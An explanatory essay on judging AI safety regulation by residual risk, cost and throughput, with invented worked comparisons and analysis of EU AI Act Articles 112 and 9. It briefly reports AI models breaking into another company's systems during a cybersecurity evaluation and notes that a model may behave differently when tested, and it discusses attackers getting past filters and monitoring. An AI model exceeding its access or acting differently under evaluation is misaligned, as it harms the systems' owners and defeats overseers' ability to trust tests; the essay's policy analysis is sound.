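# How to judge AI safety regulation: residual risk, cost, compute and throughput as outcome measures

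## What a safety regime does and what can be measured about it

AI safety regulation requires companies to keep their AI systems from doing serious harm. For example, a hiring tool might reject qualified applicants because of their age, or a chatbot might guide someone through an attack on a hospital's computers. Most of these laws are only a few years old, and the governments that passed them will eventually have to decide whether to keep, tighten or drop them. Their decisions will depend a good deal on what officials choose to measure. Officials could count injuries, estimate the remaining danger, add up what firms spent, or count the reviews the agency finished. A regime can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

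A regime is a set of safety rules and the bodies that apply and enforce them. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of an American study of safety rules for dangerous industries, uses the word more narrowly to mean all the binding commands that govern an industry. The wider definition is better for evaluation because a rule that nobody enforces may change very little.

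### What the rules require

AI safety regimes use a fairly small set of duties. In a risk assessment, the developer works out how a system could cause harm and how likely that is. It tests the system, for instance by having specialists try to get dangerous instructions out of it. It adds safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, limits on who gets access, or a person who checks the system's decisions. An auditor from outside the development team, and sometimes from outside the company, checks that the developer did what it claimed. If something still goes wrong, the developer reports the incident to the authorities.

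The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, requires risk management, documentation and human oversight for uses on its high-risk list, and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

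Chemical plants and pipelines have long been subject to duties like these, which the National Academies classify in two ways. A rule can require a means (install this type of valve) or an end (keep emissions below this level). It can also target a single contributing cause ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). Requirements to analyse threats or run a safety management programme are macro-means rules. Managers must study the whole danger and plan for it, but the firm chooses the precautions. Much of what frontier-AI law requires resembles these rules.

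As the National Academies point out, macro-means rules do not require a firm to reach any particular level of risk. A developer could write the plan, run the analysis, pass the audit and still release a dangerous system without breaking such a rule. American fuel-economy rules, by contrast, require each carmaker to reach a specified average across its fleet, so the figure officials check for compliance is very nearly the outcome the government wanted. AI safety has no agreed number of that kind, so officials cannot tell from a perfect compliance record whether the systems being released are safe.

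### From the rule to the harm

*Achieving Regulatory Excellence* (2016) describes regulators as public institutions that solve problems by steering the behaviour of people and organisations. This prevents harm only indirectly, because the agency applies a rule, a firm changes its behaviour in response, the change adds or improves a safeguard, and the safeguard prevents harm. Any of these steps can fail. The firm may comply only on paper, or it may already have been doing what the rule requires. The safeguard may not stop a determined attacker. Sparrow (2020), in *Fundamentals of Regulatory Design*, places regulators between laws as enacted and protections as delivered, and most of the difficulty in evaluating regulators comes from the number of steps between the two.

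A seat-belt law has the same links as an AI law and is much easier to picture.

| Link | Seat belts | Frontier AI | Figures that read the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authorities apply the rule | Police stop drivers | An agency reviews safety plans | Tickets issued; reviews completed |
| Behaviour changes | Drivers buckle up | Developers test models before release | Share of drivers wearing belts; share of developers who test |
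| The safeguard works | The belt holds in a crash | A filter blocks a dangerous request | Crash-test results; share of attacks blocked |
| Harm falls | Fewer people die | Fewer people come to harm | Deaths per mile driven; injuries, or an estimate of expected harm |

This example illustrates the basic terms of evaluation. An outcome measure captures the harm that the regime exists to reduce, here road deaths. Dividing deaths by miles driven gives a rate, and the miles are the exposure, the number of opportunities for harm. An output measure counts what the authorities or firms did, such as tickets written. A proxy is a quantity that an evaluator uses in place of the outcome because it is easier or quicker to observe. Belt-wearing, which an observer can estimate in an afternoon, becomes a proxy only when someone uses it to draw conclusions about deaths, and those conclusions need to be tested.

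Expected harm is the severity of each possible event multiplied by its probability, added up over all the events. Inherent risk is the expected harm before any safeguards or rules take effect, and residual risk is the expected harm that remains once they are in place. Last year's deaths are a decent guide to the residual risk of everyday crashes in a large country, but a very poor guide to that of rare disasters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a technology carries a one in a hundred chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year, but in ninety-nine years out of a hundred the count will be zero. Sparrow describes how, as a result, people blame the regulator for inattention after a disaster, but after a long quiet spell forget why they wanted protection and start complaining about red tape.

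The counterfactual is what would have happened over the same period without the regime. People easily confuse it with inherent risk, which makes the regime look more effective than it is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country would expect 1,000 road deaths a year with no seat belts and no other precautions. Carmakers would have fitted belts anyway and many drivers would have worn them, so the country would expect 600 deaths without the law, compared with 450 with it.

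Effect of the regime = counterfactual harm − residual risk = 600 − 450 = 150 deaths avoided

Subtracting from the inherent risk would credit the law with 550. AI developers also test and restrict their models for their own reasons, such as reputation or fear of lawsuits, so anyone who evaluates an AI law could make the same mistake.

Comparing this year's harm with last year's has the same problem. *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization* (Sparrow, 2015) defines success in controlling harm as spotting a problem early and suppressing it before it does much damage. An agency that manages this will have no large decline to show, because harm can fall sharply only where a problem has first grown out of control. An AI regulator that did its job this well would have low, flat harm figures, but so would one that was merely lucky.

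### Sparrow's four tiers

Malcolm Sparrow, who teaches regulators at Harvard's Kennedy School, sorts measures of a regulator's performance into four tiers: (1) effects on harm; (2) the behaviour of those it regulates, including how far they comply; (3) the agency's own activity; and (4) its use of resources. The Victorian Government's *Monitoring and Reporting Practice Note* (2025), written for regulators in the Australian state, similarly separates the performance of regulatory activities from their effectiveness in changing behaviour and reducing harm.

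Residual risk belongs in the first tier because it estimates in advance the harm that an injury count records afterward. Throughput, the number of models or reports a regime processes in a given time, belongs in the third. Compliance cost, the amount firms spend to meet the rules, belongs in the fourth, along with the agency's own budget.

Compute, the amount of calculation used to train, run or test a model, is harder to place because people use it for two different purposes. The compute a developer uses for safety tests is a resource, so it belongs in the fourth tier with money. But some laws also use training compute to determine which models they cover, on the theory that bigger training runs produce more dangerous systems. Training compute is then a proxy for a model's inherent risk and doesn't measure how well the regulation works.

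The scale has no obvious tier for whether an AI safeguard works. A filter's success rate, for example, falls between measures of the developer's behaviour and measures of harm. Much of the technical evidence on AI safety is of this kind.

Sparrow reports an argument by Mark Moore, another scholar of policing, that bears on how the tiers combine. The New York police had treated crime statistics as their "bottom line". Moore objected that a fall in crime is more like a company's gross revenue, and that the money and force the police used to get it are costs to subtract. On this view, the harm a regime prevents has to be weighed against its costs, so low cost doesn't justify a regime that prevents nothing, and an effective regime can still cost too much. The argument also shows that measures in the third tier are ambiguous. Sparrow says that in the early days of New York's system the department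 seems to have taken pride in huge numbers of arrests, which Moore would have counted as a cost. An AI audit is ambiguous in the same way, because the agency lists it as an achievement but the firm has to pay for it.

### Why activity figures come so easily

The public would presumably like to hear about the first tier, but it mostly hears about the third. Sparrow (2008), in *Puzzles of measurement*, traces this to the way agencies organise their work. An agency divided into units such as an enforcement branch or an inspection programme naturally describes its year by listing what each unit did. Police report arrests, the American workplace-safety agency reports site visits and millions of dollars in fines, and customs officers report containers searched and contraband seized. Officials like these numbers to be large and preferably rising, and they can divide them by staff or budget to get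 a productivity figure. Sparrow instead asks such agencies to "show me harms you have controlled."

These figures are easy to collect because the work produces them. Once an inspector files a report, the agency can count an inspection without doing a survey or establishing causes. Sparrow notes that the easiest thing to measure about any specialist unit is its quantity of work: cases closed, audits completed, hours of training delivered. Repetitive work such as issuing permits also generates data on volume, speed, accuracy, cost per transaction and client satisfaction. An office that reviews AI safety filings could report all five every month without knowing whether anyone was safer.

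Sparrow gives the example of an imaginary police department. Drug arrests are up 30 percent on last year, and the department has announced record seizures. But the share of prosecutions that end in jail and the street prices of drugs have both fallen to record lows. Sparrow interprets this as a sign that the strategy may be failing, with arrests using up the courts' capacity while the drug trade continues. An imaginary example can't show how often this happens, but it does show that activity figures alone could not have revealed the problem.

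Outcomes, by contrast, are hard to measure. Moynihan (2023) observes that governments tend to keep for themselves the jobs in which several values compete and results are hard to measure. The British Food Standards Agency cites the country's National Audit Office as saying that the benefits of regulation are not easy to quantify. Some of the difficulty is avoidable, though. The OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* reports that fewer than half of member countries build clear benchmarks and performance indicators into rules when they design them, which leaves evaluators to reconstruct a baseline afterwards. Agencies also have budgets to defend, and in an article quoted in Starling Insights' *How Regulators Are Measuring Their Own Performance* (2026), the journalist Paul Leavoy calls publishing a dashboard or a target a low-cost way to show discipline when asking for more staff.

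Bennear and Dickinson describe a habit of "bean counting", in which people judge an environmental agency by its inspections and fines, even though the connection between those and a cleaner environment is imperfect and often poorly understood. Metzenbaum (2015), in *Environmental Compliance and Enforcement Measurement*, argues that regulators without a strong system for measuring outcomes run a high risk of being wasteful and ineffective. That seems likely, but it is an argument about good management, and we would need to compare agencies to confirm it.

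Activity counts still have some value. An agency that completes no reviews is probably not enforcing a review requirement, and a manager needs to know about a backlog. Sparrow would resist the search for any single deciding number. He points out that the pilot of a Boeing 737 has at least fifty kinds of information available and treats none of them as a performance indicator. The comparison is persuasive for someone running an agency from day to day, but a legislature that must renew or repeal a law has to reach a verdict. Sparrow himself endorses the management scholar Robert Behn's view that different purposes need different measures. Activity data can help to motivate a team, but evaluating an agency as a whole means linking what it did to what happened in society, and allowing for outside influences.

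The choice of outcome measure can change which safety regime looks better. Two invented regimes each govern the same AI sector for a year in which 100 serious injuries would be expected without any rules. The first completes 300 reviews, costs firms $20 million, uses little compute on testing and leaves an expected 90 injuries. The second completes 60 reviews, costs firms $50 million, uses ten times as much compute and leaves an expected 40 injuries. The first has higher throughput, lower total cost and lower compute use, but the second leaves less than half as many injuries and costs less for each injury avoided, at about $830,000 against $2 million.

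## Deciding what the regime should be judged on

Anyone who sees the figures before choosing a measure can choose the one that gives the answer they wanted. A minister can defend a new agency by citing its 300 reviews, while a trade association that opposes it cites what they cost. A government can prevent some of this by writing down, before the results come in, which harm the regime should reduce and how it will choose between regimes. Few governments are that systematic. The Food Standards Agency cites a 2021 OECD finding that fewer than a quarter of member states systematically assess whether their regulations achieve their objectives.

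### Writing down the harm

A usable statement names the harm, the people exposed to it, the period and the counterfactual.

Naming the harm is hard because AI causes very different kinds. In Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar describes two cases from 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In January, Google and Character.ai, a chatbot company, agreed to settle a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had used the chatbot heavily. A rule about containing models during tests could prevent another break-in without making any chatbot safer for teenagers. If the harm is named only as "AI harm", officials can later claim credit for whichever kind happened to fall.

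Governments can also pick the wrong harm. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, recall that officials in the early days of steam trains mainly feared that passengers would suffocate at speeds over 20 miles an hour. They paid too little attention to the much greater danger of exploding boilers. Judged only by the number of passengers who suffocated, railway rules would have looked successful however many boilers exploded. Officials therefore need to be able to amend the statement as they learn more. They should also keep reporting on the old terms, so that they can't use an amendment to drop a bad result.

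The people exposed may include many who never use the product, such as a hospital patient harmed by an attack that someone else planned with a chatbot. The statement should also specify whether the evaluator will count total harm or the risk to each exposed person, because the two can move in opposite directions. If, hypothetically, the number of users tripled while the injury rate halved, each user would be safer but total injuries would rise by half.

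The evaluation period matters because costs and benefits arrive at different times. Firms may spend heavily in the first year on staff and testing systems that they then use for a decade, so a one-year evaluation can make a sound regime look wasteful. Rare disasters are also unlikely to happen within a single year.

The government has to define the counterfactual by saying which laws and voluntary precautions would continue without the regime. Levine (2025), in the Cato Institute's *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation*, urges American legislators to take stock of their existing regulatory tools before they write new AI law. His aim is to avoid unnecessary rules, but the same inventory would serve as a first draft of the counterfactual. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser ask what baseline people have in mind when they call AI biased or unreliable, given that human advisers have similar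 failings. The harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice, for example, depends partly on what its users would have heard elsewhere.

An invented statement might read:

> The regime exists to reduce deaths, serious injuries and financial losses from AI systems on sale in this country. Everyone who lives here counts as exposed, whether or not they use the systems. The evaluation will cover total expected harm in each year from 2027 to 2031. It will compare that harm with what would have happened without this law if liability law and developers' voluntary testing had continued.

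### Four decision rules

The statement specifies what harm to measure, but someone still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. There are four possible rules for deciding this. In the formulas, *H* is the harm in the counterfactual, *R* is the residual risk under the regime, and *C* is the regime's cost to firms and government, all for the same period. Later sections describe how evaluators estimate *R* and *C*.

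| Rule | Formula | What someone must fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Least residual risk within a budget | Minimise *R*, subject to *C* ≤ budget | The most that society will spend |
| Least cost under a risk ceiling | Minimise *C*, subject to *R* ≤ ceiling | The most risk that society will accept |
| Greatest net benefit | Maximise (*H* − *R*) − *C* | A money value for each kind of harm |
| Lowest cost per unit of harm averted | Minimise *C* ÷ (*H* − *R*) | A unit of harm, such as a death or an injury |

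American agencies already use numerical limits on risk, mostly to decide when to step in. According to the National Academies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers listing a type of waste as hazardous if it adds more than 1 in 100,000 to a person's lifetime cancer risk, and presumes it must list the waste if the added risk is above 1 in 10,000. The workplace-safety agency uses 1 in 1,000 for potentially fatal exposures on the job. These figures limit the risk to each person but not the total number of people harmed. If 100 million people each carried a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, about 10,000 of them would get cancer.

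Because the counterfactual *H* is the same for every regime under comparison, the regime with the greatest net benefit is the one with the smallest sum of *R* and *C*. An evaluator can therefore rank two regimes without knowing *H*, but needs *H* to tell whether either is better than no regime.

A 1993 US executive order directs agencies to choose the approach with the greatest net benefits unless a statute requires something else. The White House budget office gives detailed guidance in Circular A-4, whose position on cost per unit of harm has changed. The Center for Effective Government's *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making* describes a requirement for cost-effectiveness analysis, meaning cost per life saved or a similar unit, for all major health and safety standards. The 2023 edition did not require this analysis and encouraged agencies to compare benefits with costs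 instead, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4*. The budget office withdrew that edition in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a country expects $10 billion of harm from AI each year with no regime, and is choosing between two regimes, A and B. The figures are invented.

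| | No regime | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm that remains | $10bn | $4bn | $6bn |
| Cost | $0 | $1.5bn | $0.3bn |
| Models reviewed | 0 | 60 | 200 |
| Harm averted | $0 | $6bn | $4bn |
| Net benefit | $0 | $4.5bn | $3.7bn |
| Cost per dollar of harm averted | n/a | 25 cents | 7.5 cents |

Regime A leaves the least harm and has the greatest net benefit. Regime B reviews more than three times as many models as A and spends less per dollar of harm averted. Having no regime is best on cost because it costs nothing.

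The budget and the ceiling can each favor either A or B, depending on the number the government sets, so a legislature that picks a rule without setting the number has not yet chosen between them. With a budget of $1 billion, A is unaffordable and B wins, but with $2 billion A wins. If the ceiling on remaining harm is $5 billion, only A qualifies. If it is $7 billion, both qualify and B wins because it is cheaper.

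None of the four formulas includes the number of reviews. That number looks even less useful as a measure because the harm averted per review is $100 million under A and $20 million under B.

B's advantage per dollar should be interpreted more carefully, because it is an average over everything B does. A government that could adopt B for $0.3 billion needs to know what it would get for the extra cost of A.

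Incremental ratio = extra cost ÷ extra harm averted = $1.2bn ÷ $2bn = 60 cents per dollar

Each extra dollar of protection costs 60 cents, much more than the average dollar under B, but it is still worth buying. For this reason, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a guide for American agencies, tells them to emphasise net benefits, and quotes Circular A-4's warning that the ratio of benefits to costs "is not a meaningful indicator of net benefits". *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, from HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, rejects arbitrary thresholds for benefit-cost ratios and denies that the ministry allocates money simply by ranking projects with different objectives by their ratios.

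Ratios are more useful when a fixed budget has to cover many programmes. If the $1.2 billion could avert $5 billion of harm in road safety, for example, the country should choose B and spend the difference on roads. This only works if someone moves the money, which is far from certain when private firms bear most of the cost.

A's lead on net benefit is $0.8 billion, so it disappears if A costs $2.3 billion instead of $1.5 billion, or if it leaves $4.8 billion of harm instead of $4 billion. Estimates of expected harm from AI could easily be off by more than that, so an evaluator should report these break-even points along with the ranking.

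Changing the counterfactual can reverse the ranking on cost per dollar of harm averted without changing the gap in net benefit. Suppose that developers would have taken more precautions on their own, so that the harm without a regime is $6.2 billion, while A and B still leave $4 billion and $6 billion. A remains $0.8 billion ahead of B on net benefit. But B now costs $0.3 billion and averts only $0.2 billion of harm, which makes it worse than no regime. B's cost is $1.50 per dollar of harm averted, against about 68 cents for A. The ranking on cost per dollar reverses once the harm without a regime falls below $6.5 billion.

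### The dispute over which measure comes first

Sparrow thinks his demand to see harms controlled applies more strongly to regulators, because they impose costs on other people. He says those they regulate have every right to know that the burdens achieved something. Judging a regime first on harm therefore partly protects businesses. A firm that pays for an audit has as much reason as anyone to ask whether the audit made people safer.

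The legal scholar in Homeland Security News Wire also begins with harm, but defines it as damage to interests that the law protects, such as privacy, autonomy, equality and safety. Those interests would determine legal duties across different technologies and organisations. The article contrasts this approach with the common habit of treating regulation as a trade-off between the risks of AI and the risks of regulating it. Harm defined by protected interests is hard to express as a single figure for residual risk. An applicant whom a hiring tool rejects because of her race has been wronged even if she finds a better job the next week, and adding her case to a total in dollars leaves out that wrong. An evaluator who accepts this view might set a separate limit on harm to each interest.

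Economists can reply that a pure harm-first rule always leads to choosing the stricter regime. A third regime might leave $3.9 billion of harm and cost $20 billion. It would leave less residual risk than A, but it would cost nearly $14 billion more than the harm it averts. Most people who put harm first would reject it too, so in practice they accept some limit on cost. They disagree with economists about whether a government can price harms well enough to subtract a regime's costs from the harm it averts.

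The Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group with a side in the argument, describes a case where the pricing failed. The EPA was writing a rule on cooling systems that kill fish, and it could put a money value on only some of the benefits. It relied on the unpriced benefits to argue for a fairly protective standard. The White House office that reviews regulations made the EPA adopt a weaker option. That option had smaller benefits but larger "net benefits" in the EPA's own estimates, which in effect counted the unpriced benefits as zero.

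The same thing could happen with AI, because there is a conventional price for a lost life but mostly none for manipulation or a loss of privacy. An evaluator can at least work out how large the unpriced harm would have to be to change the decision. In the example above, B would rank above A only if it prevented at least $0.8 billion more unpriced harm than A did. Officials can debate whether that is plausible without agreeing on an exact price.

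Cost-benefit analysis also can't determine what a government's objectives should be. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British guidance on appraisal, helps officials compare the costs, benefits and risks of different ways to reach an objective, but says that it does not set the objectives. Ministers can therefore take the harm-first view when they write the statement at the start of the process, and officials can use cost-benefit analysis afterwards.

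Levine objects that the usual calculations leave out most of the cost of regulation. In the short run, he counts the expense of administering a rule plus the output people forgo because of it. In the long run, he counts the projects and products that never appear. He cites what he calls bullish projections, from Goldman Sachs and others, that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10 percent within a few years. If a regime delayed gains of that size even slightly, the loss could far exceed what firms spend on compliance.

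This objection changes the size of *C* but doesn't require a different rule. Forgone output counts as a cost of both regimes, and the ranking depends on the difference between them. If A suppressed at least $0.8 billion a year more in useful innovation than B, B would have the greater net benefit.

It is hard to show that regulation caused the loss. Levine points out that the seven largest American technology firms are together worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the European Union, and that investors put 165 percent more venture capital into American startups than into European ones in 2023. He names European regulation as a key cause. The comparison can't isolate the effect of regulation, because several of the American giants were already dominant before Europe passed its data-protection law or its AI Act, and the two economies differ in many other ways, including how easily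 a young company can raise money.

Crews (2023), in *OMB Circular A-4 Leaves Out Most of the Regulatory Costberg*, would go further and replace net-benefit analysis with cost "budgeting". A cap on total regulatory cost has the advantage of forcing agencies to set priorities. Without a measure of harm, though, it gives no reason to prefer A to B, or either to nothing. It would also add to an existing imbalance. According to *OECD reviews literature on measuring* (2012), David Parker and Colin Kirkpatrick's literature survey for the OECD found more research on the costs of regulation than on its benefits, so the literature may miss the true effect on welfare.

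Precaution matters most where harm could be irreversible. The rules so far treat $4 billion of expected harm the same whether it comes from thousands of frauds or from a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose B's remaining $6 billion is all routine harm, while A's $4 billion is $2 billion in routine harm plus a 0.2 percent chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster. A still has the lower expected harm, but the disaster has roughly a one in ten chance of happening over fifty years. Someone who thought a country could not recover from it might cap the yearly chance at 0.1 percent and choose B.

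Levine describes the precautionary principle as prohibiting innovations until someone shows they are safe, and objects that it delays or prevents breakthroughs. He also applies the label to laws that make developers identify and mitigate harms in advance, a much milder requirement. His objection is strong against a general ban on anything unproven, since blocking a medicine can cause deaths that are as irreversible as those from a dangerous product. It is weaker against a limit on only the risk of unrecoverable disasters. Even that limit requires estimating a very small probability, and people's estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred.

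Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. They compare waiting to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up, and say that not acting is also a decision. They add that governments get more than one attempt, because they can change a rule that turns out badly. This seems right for most AI harms, and it favours trying a regime and measuring it. This argument is less reassuring about a disaster that could happen before the first evaluation is finished.

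### When cost or speed may decide

An evaluator can choose between regimes on cost after showing that the cheaper one leaves no more harm than the other. Failing to find a difference in harm does not show this, because a small or careless study will usually fail to find one. It is better to set in advance the largest increase in harm that would still count as "no worse", as researchers do in trials of cheaper medicines.

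Suppose A leaves $4 billion of harm, the government sets this margin at $0.5 billion, and it is considering a simpler version of A. If the estimated harm under the simpler version is between $3.7 billion and $4.3 billion, that version passes, and the government can choose it because it is cheaper. If the estimate is between $2 billion and $6 billion, the midpoint is the same, but the simpler version fails because it could be much worse than A. By the same test, an agency that halves the time it takes to review models has improved if residual risk stays within the margin.

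Speed deserves more weight where delay does harm. Levine mentions life-saving therapies that AI regulation might obstruct. Suppose a diagnostic tool would prevent ten deaths a month, and a six-month review would catch faults that would have killed 40 people. The delay would lead to 60 deaths, so the review would do more harm than good. If the agency could catch the same faults in three months, the delay would lead to 30 deaths and the review would still prevent 40. A slow review of a security update raises the same problem, because the vulnerability stays open during the review.

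When delaying a product causes deaths, the evaluator should add those deaths to the residual risk and keep the original decision rule. The agency then gets credit for speed only where speed helps someone. If it were judged on the number of reviews completed, it would get the same credit for speeding up reviews of products that nobody urgently needed.

### Article 112 of the EU AI Act

The EU has already specified what it will review. The European Commission's online edition of the provision, *Article 112*, has thirteen paragraphs, seven of which set a timetable.

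| Paragraph | When | What the Commission must review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every year while the Commission's delegated powers last | Whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices |
| 2 | By 2 August 2028, then every four years | New headings on the high-risk list; the list of systems with extra transparency duties; ways to make supervision and governance more effective |
| 3 | By 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including the structure of enforcement and the possible need for an EU agency |
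| 5 | By 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, works well and has enough powers and resources |
| 6 | By 2 August 2028, then every four years | Progress on standards for developing general-purpose models with less energy |
| 7 | By 2 August 2028, then every three years | The impact and effectiveness of voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk |
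| 13 | By 2 August 2031 | Enforcement during the Act's first years |

The delegated powers in paragraph 1 let the Commission change parts of the Act without new legislation. They run for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, according to the amending law published by the Council of the EU (2026). The yearly review will therefore continue until at least 2029.

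Paragraph 4 lists what deserves "specific attention" in the Commission's reports under paragraph 2: the money, technology and staff of the national authorities; the penalties that member states have applied; the technical standards that support the Act; and the number of companies entering the market, including how many are small or medium-sized. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) describes an OECD framework that separates inputs, processes, outputs and outcomes. In that framework, the authorities' resources are inputs, and penalties and standards are outputs. Market entry is an outcome, but an economic one, relevant mainly to Levine's worry about lost innovation.

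None of the four items measures harm. If A and B were European regimes, a report confined to paragraph 4 could show that A's authorities had bigger budgets and that B attracted more new companies, but not that A left $2 billion less harm. Total fines would be hard to interpret even as a measure of enforcement, because a low total could mean that firms obey the law or that nobody is checking.

Later in the article, paragraph 10 addresses harm. It requires the Commission to propose amendments if necessary, taking into account new technology and the effect of AI systems on health, safety and fundamental rights. This is close to an outcome measure, but a regulator also needs to know how much the Act has changed that effect. Paragraph 11 requires the AI Office to develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels, which will guide the reviews and the addition of new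 systems to the lists of high-risk uses, banned uses and uses subject to transparency rules. To decide on additions, officials mainly need to know a system's inherent risk.

The remaining paragraphs are procedural. National authorities must supply information when the Commission asks for it (paragraph 8), the Commission must consider the views of Parliament, the Council and other bodies (paragraph 9), and amendments that affect sectors such as aviation and cars must respect those sectors' existing rules (paragraph 12).

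The article neither requires nor rules out an estimate of the harm the Act has averted, or a counterfactual. A report on "the evaluation and review of this Regulation" under paragraph 3 could include both, and the AI Office could extend its method from inherent to residual risk. The word "impact" appears only in paragraph 7, so the only explicit requirement to assess impact applies to voluntary codes, not to the Act's binding duties.

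The timetable is a further problem because the first reports under paragraph 2 of Article 112 are due on 2 August 2028, when some of the main duties for high-risk systems will have applied for eight months and the rest will have just begun. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU postponed these duties in July 2026 but left Article 112 unchanged. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring and exam grading, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys and lifts.

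A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is also exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An evaluator looking at all high-risk AI in use in 2028 would mostly be measuring harm from systems not yet subject to the duties. By the 2031 review, there will be more than three years of evidence on the listed uses, but paragraph 13 makes enforcement the subject of that review.

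## Estimating the risk that remains

All four decision rules need a figure for *R*, the harm that remains under a regime. Counts of past harm will come too late for the first reviews of the AI Act and may miss rare disasters, so the evaluator has to estimate *R* in advance. That means working out how often an attack or accident could begin, how often it would do damage, how much that damage would cost, and how much of it the safeguards prevent.

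Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, point out that the same model can be more or less dangerous with different data, hardware or users. A residual-risk figure therefore means little without a description of the setting and a list of the safeguards assumed to be working.

### Acceptable risk in European law

The AI Act uses the term "residual risk" in its rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the developer to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse. The developer must then reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control the ones it can't eliminate, and give information to the organisations that will use the system. After these measures, the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must be such that it "is judged to be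 acceptable".

The article doesn't specify who judges the risk or how much is acceptable. In practice the developer judges first, because it runs the risk management process. Paragraph 8 requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the developer has set beforehand, which makes it harder to change the pass mark after a bad result. But the threshold for a hiring tool might be an error rate, which doesn't measure how much harm the errors cause.

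*R* is also broader than the residual risk in Article 9. Paragraph 3 covers only risks that the developer could reasonably reduce through design or technical information, but a government wants to know about the others too. Article 9 also applies its test to one system at a time. If 1,000 systems each carry $1 million of expected harm a year, the country faces $1 billion of expected harm a year, even though every developer might call its own share acceptable.

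*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while legislators were still amending the draft, called the Commission's original approach to acceptability unworkable. It supported amendments that would have added reasonableness and cost-benefit considerations to the judgement. The final article limits design changes to what is technically feasible and mentions an "appropriate balance" in applying the requirements. But it contains no explicit test of cost against harm, so two developers with identical systems could in good faith reach opposite conclusions about whether a risk is acceptable.

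The main guidance for the most capable general-purpose models is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which currently means those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU AI Act.

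A developer that signs the Code agrees to assess the risks of such a model before releasing it. It writes scenarios for each systemic risk, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and compares the result with acceptance criteria that it has already described and justified. It then adds a safety margin, in case its testers failed to draw out everything the model can do or attackers get around the safeguards. The developer can release the model if the risk is still acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the analysis.

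The developer writes the criteria itself. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It may add risk estimates to these tiers but doesn't have to. The estimates can be a word such as "moderate", a position on a grid of likelihood and impact, or a range of probabilities and euros. A developer can therefore complete the acceptance step without quantifying expected harm.

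The European Commission's Code requires each developer to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the "fully elicited" model, meaning one whose testers have tried to bring out its full abilities. This reporting duty may be the most useful part of the Code for an evaluator, since the two risks are close to residual and inherent risk. If developers reported both in the same units, the AI Office could add up how much harm their safeguards were preventing, which it can't do if one developer reports "moderate" risk and another reports a range in euros.

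### From attempts to expected losses

Suppose an evaluator is worried about criminals who use an AI model to attack hospital networks. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a year | 50 | 50 attempts |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 2 successful attacks |
| Loss per success | $500m | $1bn of inherent risk |
| Share that a request filter stops | 80% | $200m remains |
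| Share of the rest that account monitoring stops | 50%, or none | $100m or $200m remains |

The last row has two answers because the evaluator knows only that monitoring stops 50% of attacks when testers try it without the filter. If the two safeguards fail independently, monitoring also stops half of the attacks that get past the filter.

Residual risk = $1bn × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = $100m

But a disguise that gets an attacker's request past the filter may also get it past the monitoring. In the worst case, monitoring catches only attacks that the filter has already stopped.

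Residual risk = $1bn × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0) = $200m

Monitoring could also happen to catch every attack that the filter misses, leaving no risk. Separate tests of the two safeguards can therefore only place the remaining risk somewhere between zero and $200 million. To narrow that range, testers have to run both safeguards together and see what gets through.

Whether a regime does any good could depend on how much the safeguards' failures overlap. Suppose the developer would have used the filter anyway and added monitoring only because a law required it. The law averts $100 million a year if the safeguards fail independently and nothing if monitoring misses everything the filter misses, yet the developer's compliance record would be the same in both cases.

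The block rate also has to be measured on attacks that would otherwise succeed. Only two of the 50 attempts would have succeeded, so a filter that blocked 40 clumsy attempts and missed those two would have a block rate of 80% and prevent no harm. Developers often get their block rates from red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) points out that the results depend on the testers' skill and creativity, which may not match those of real attackers. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

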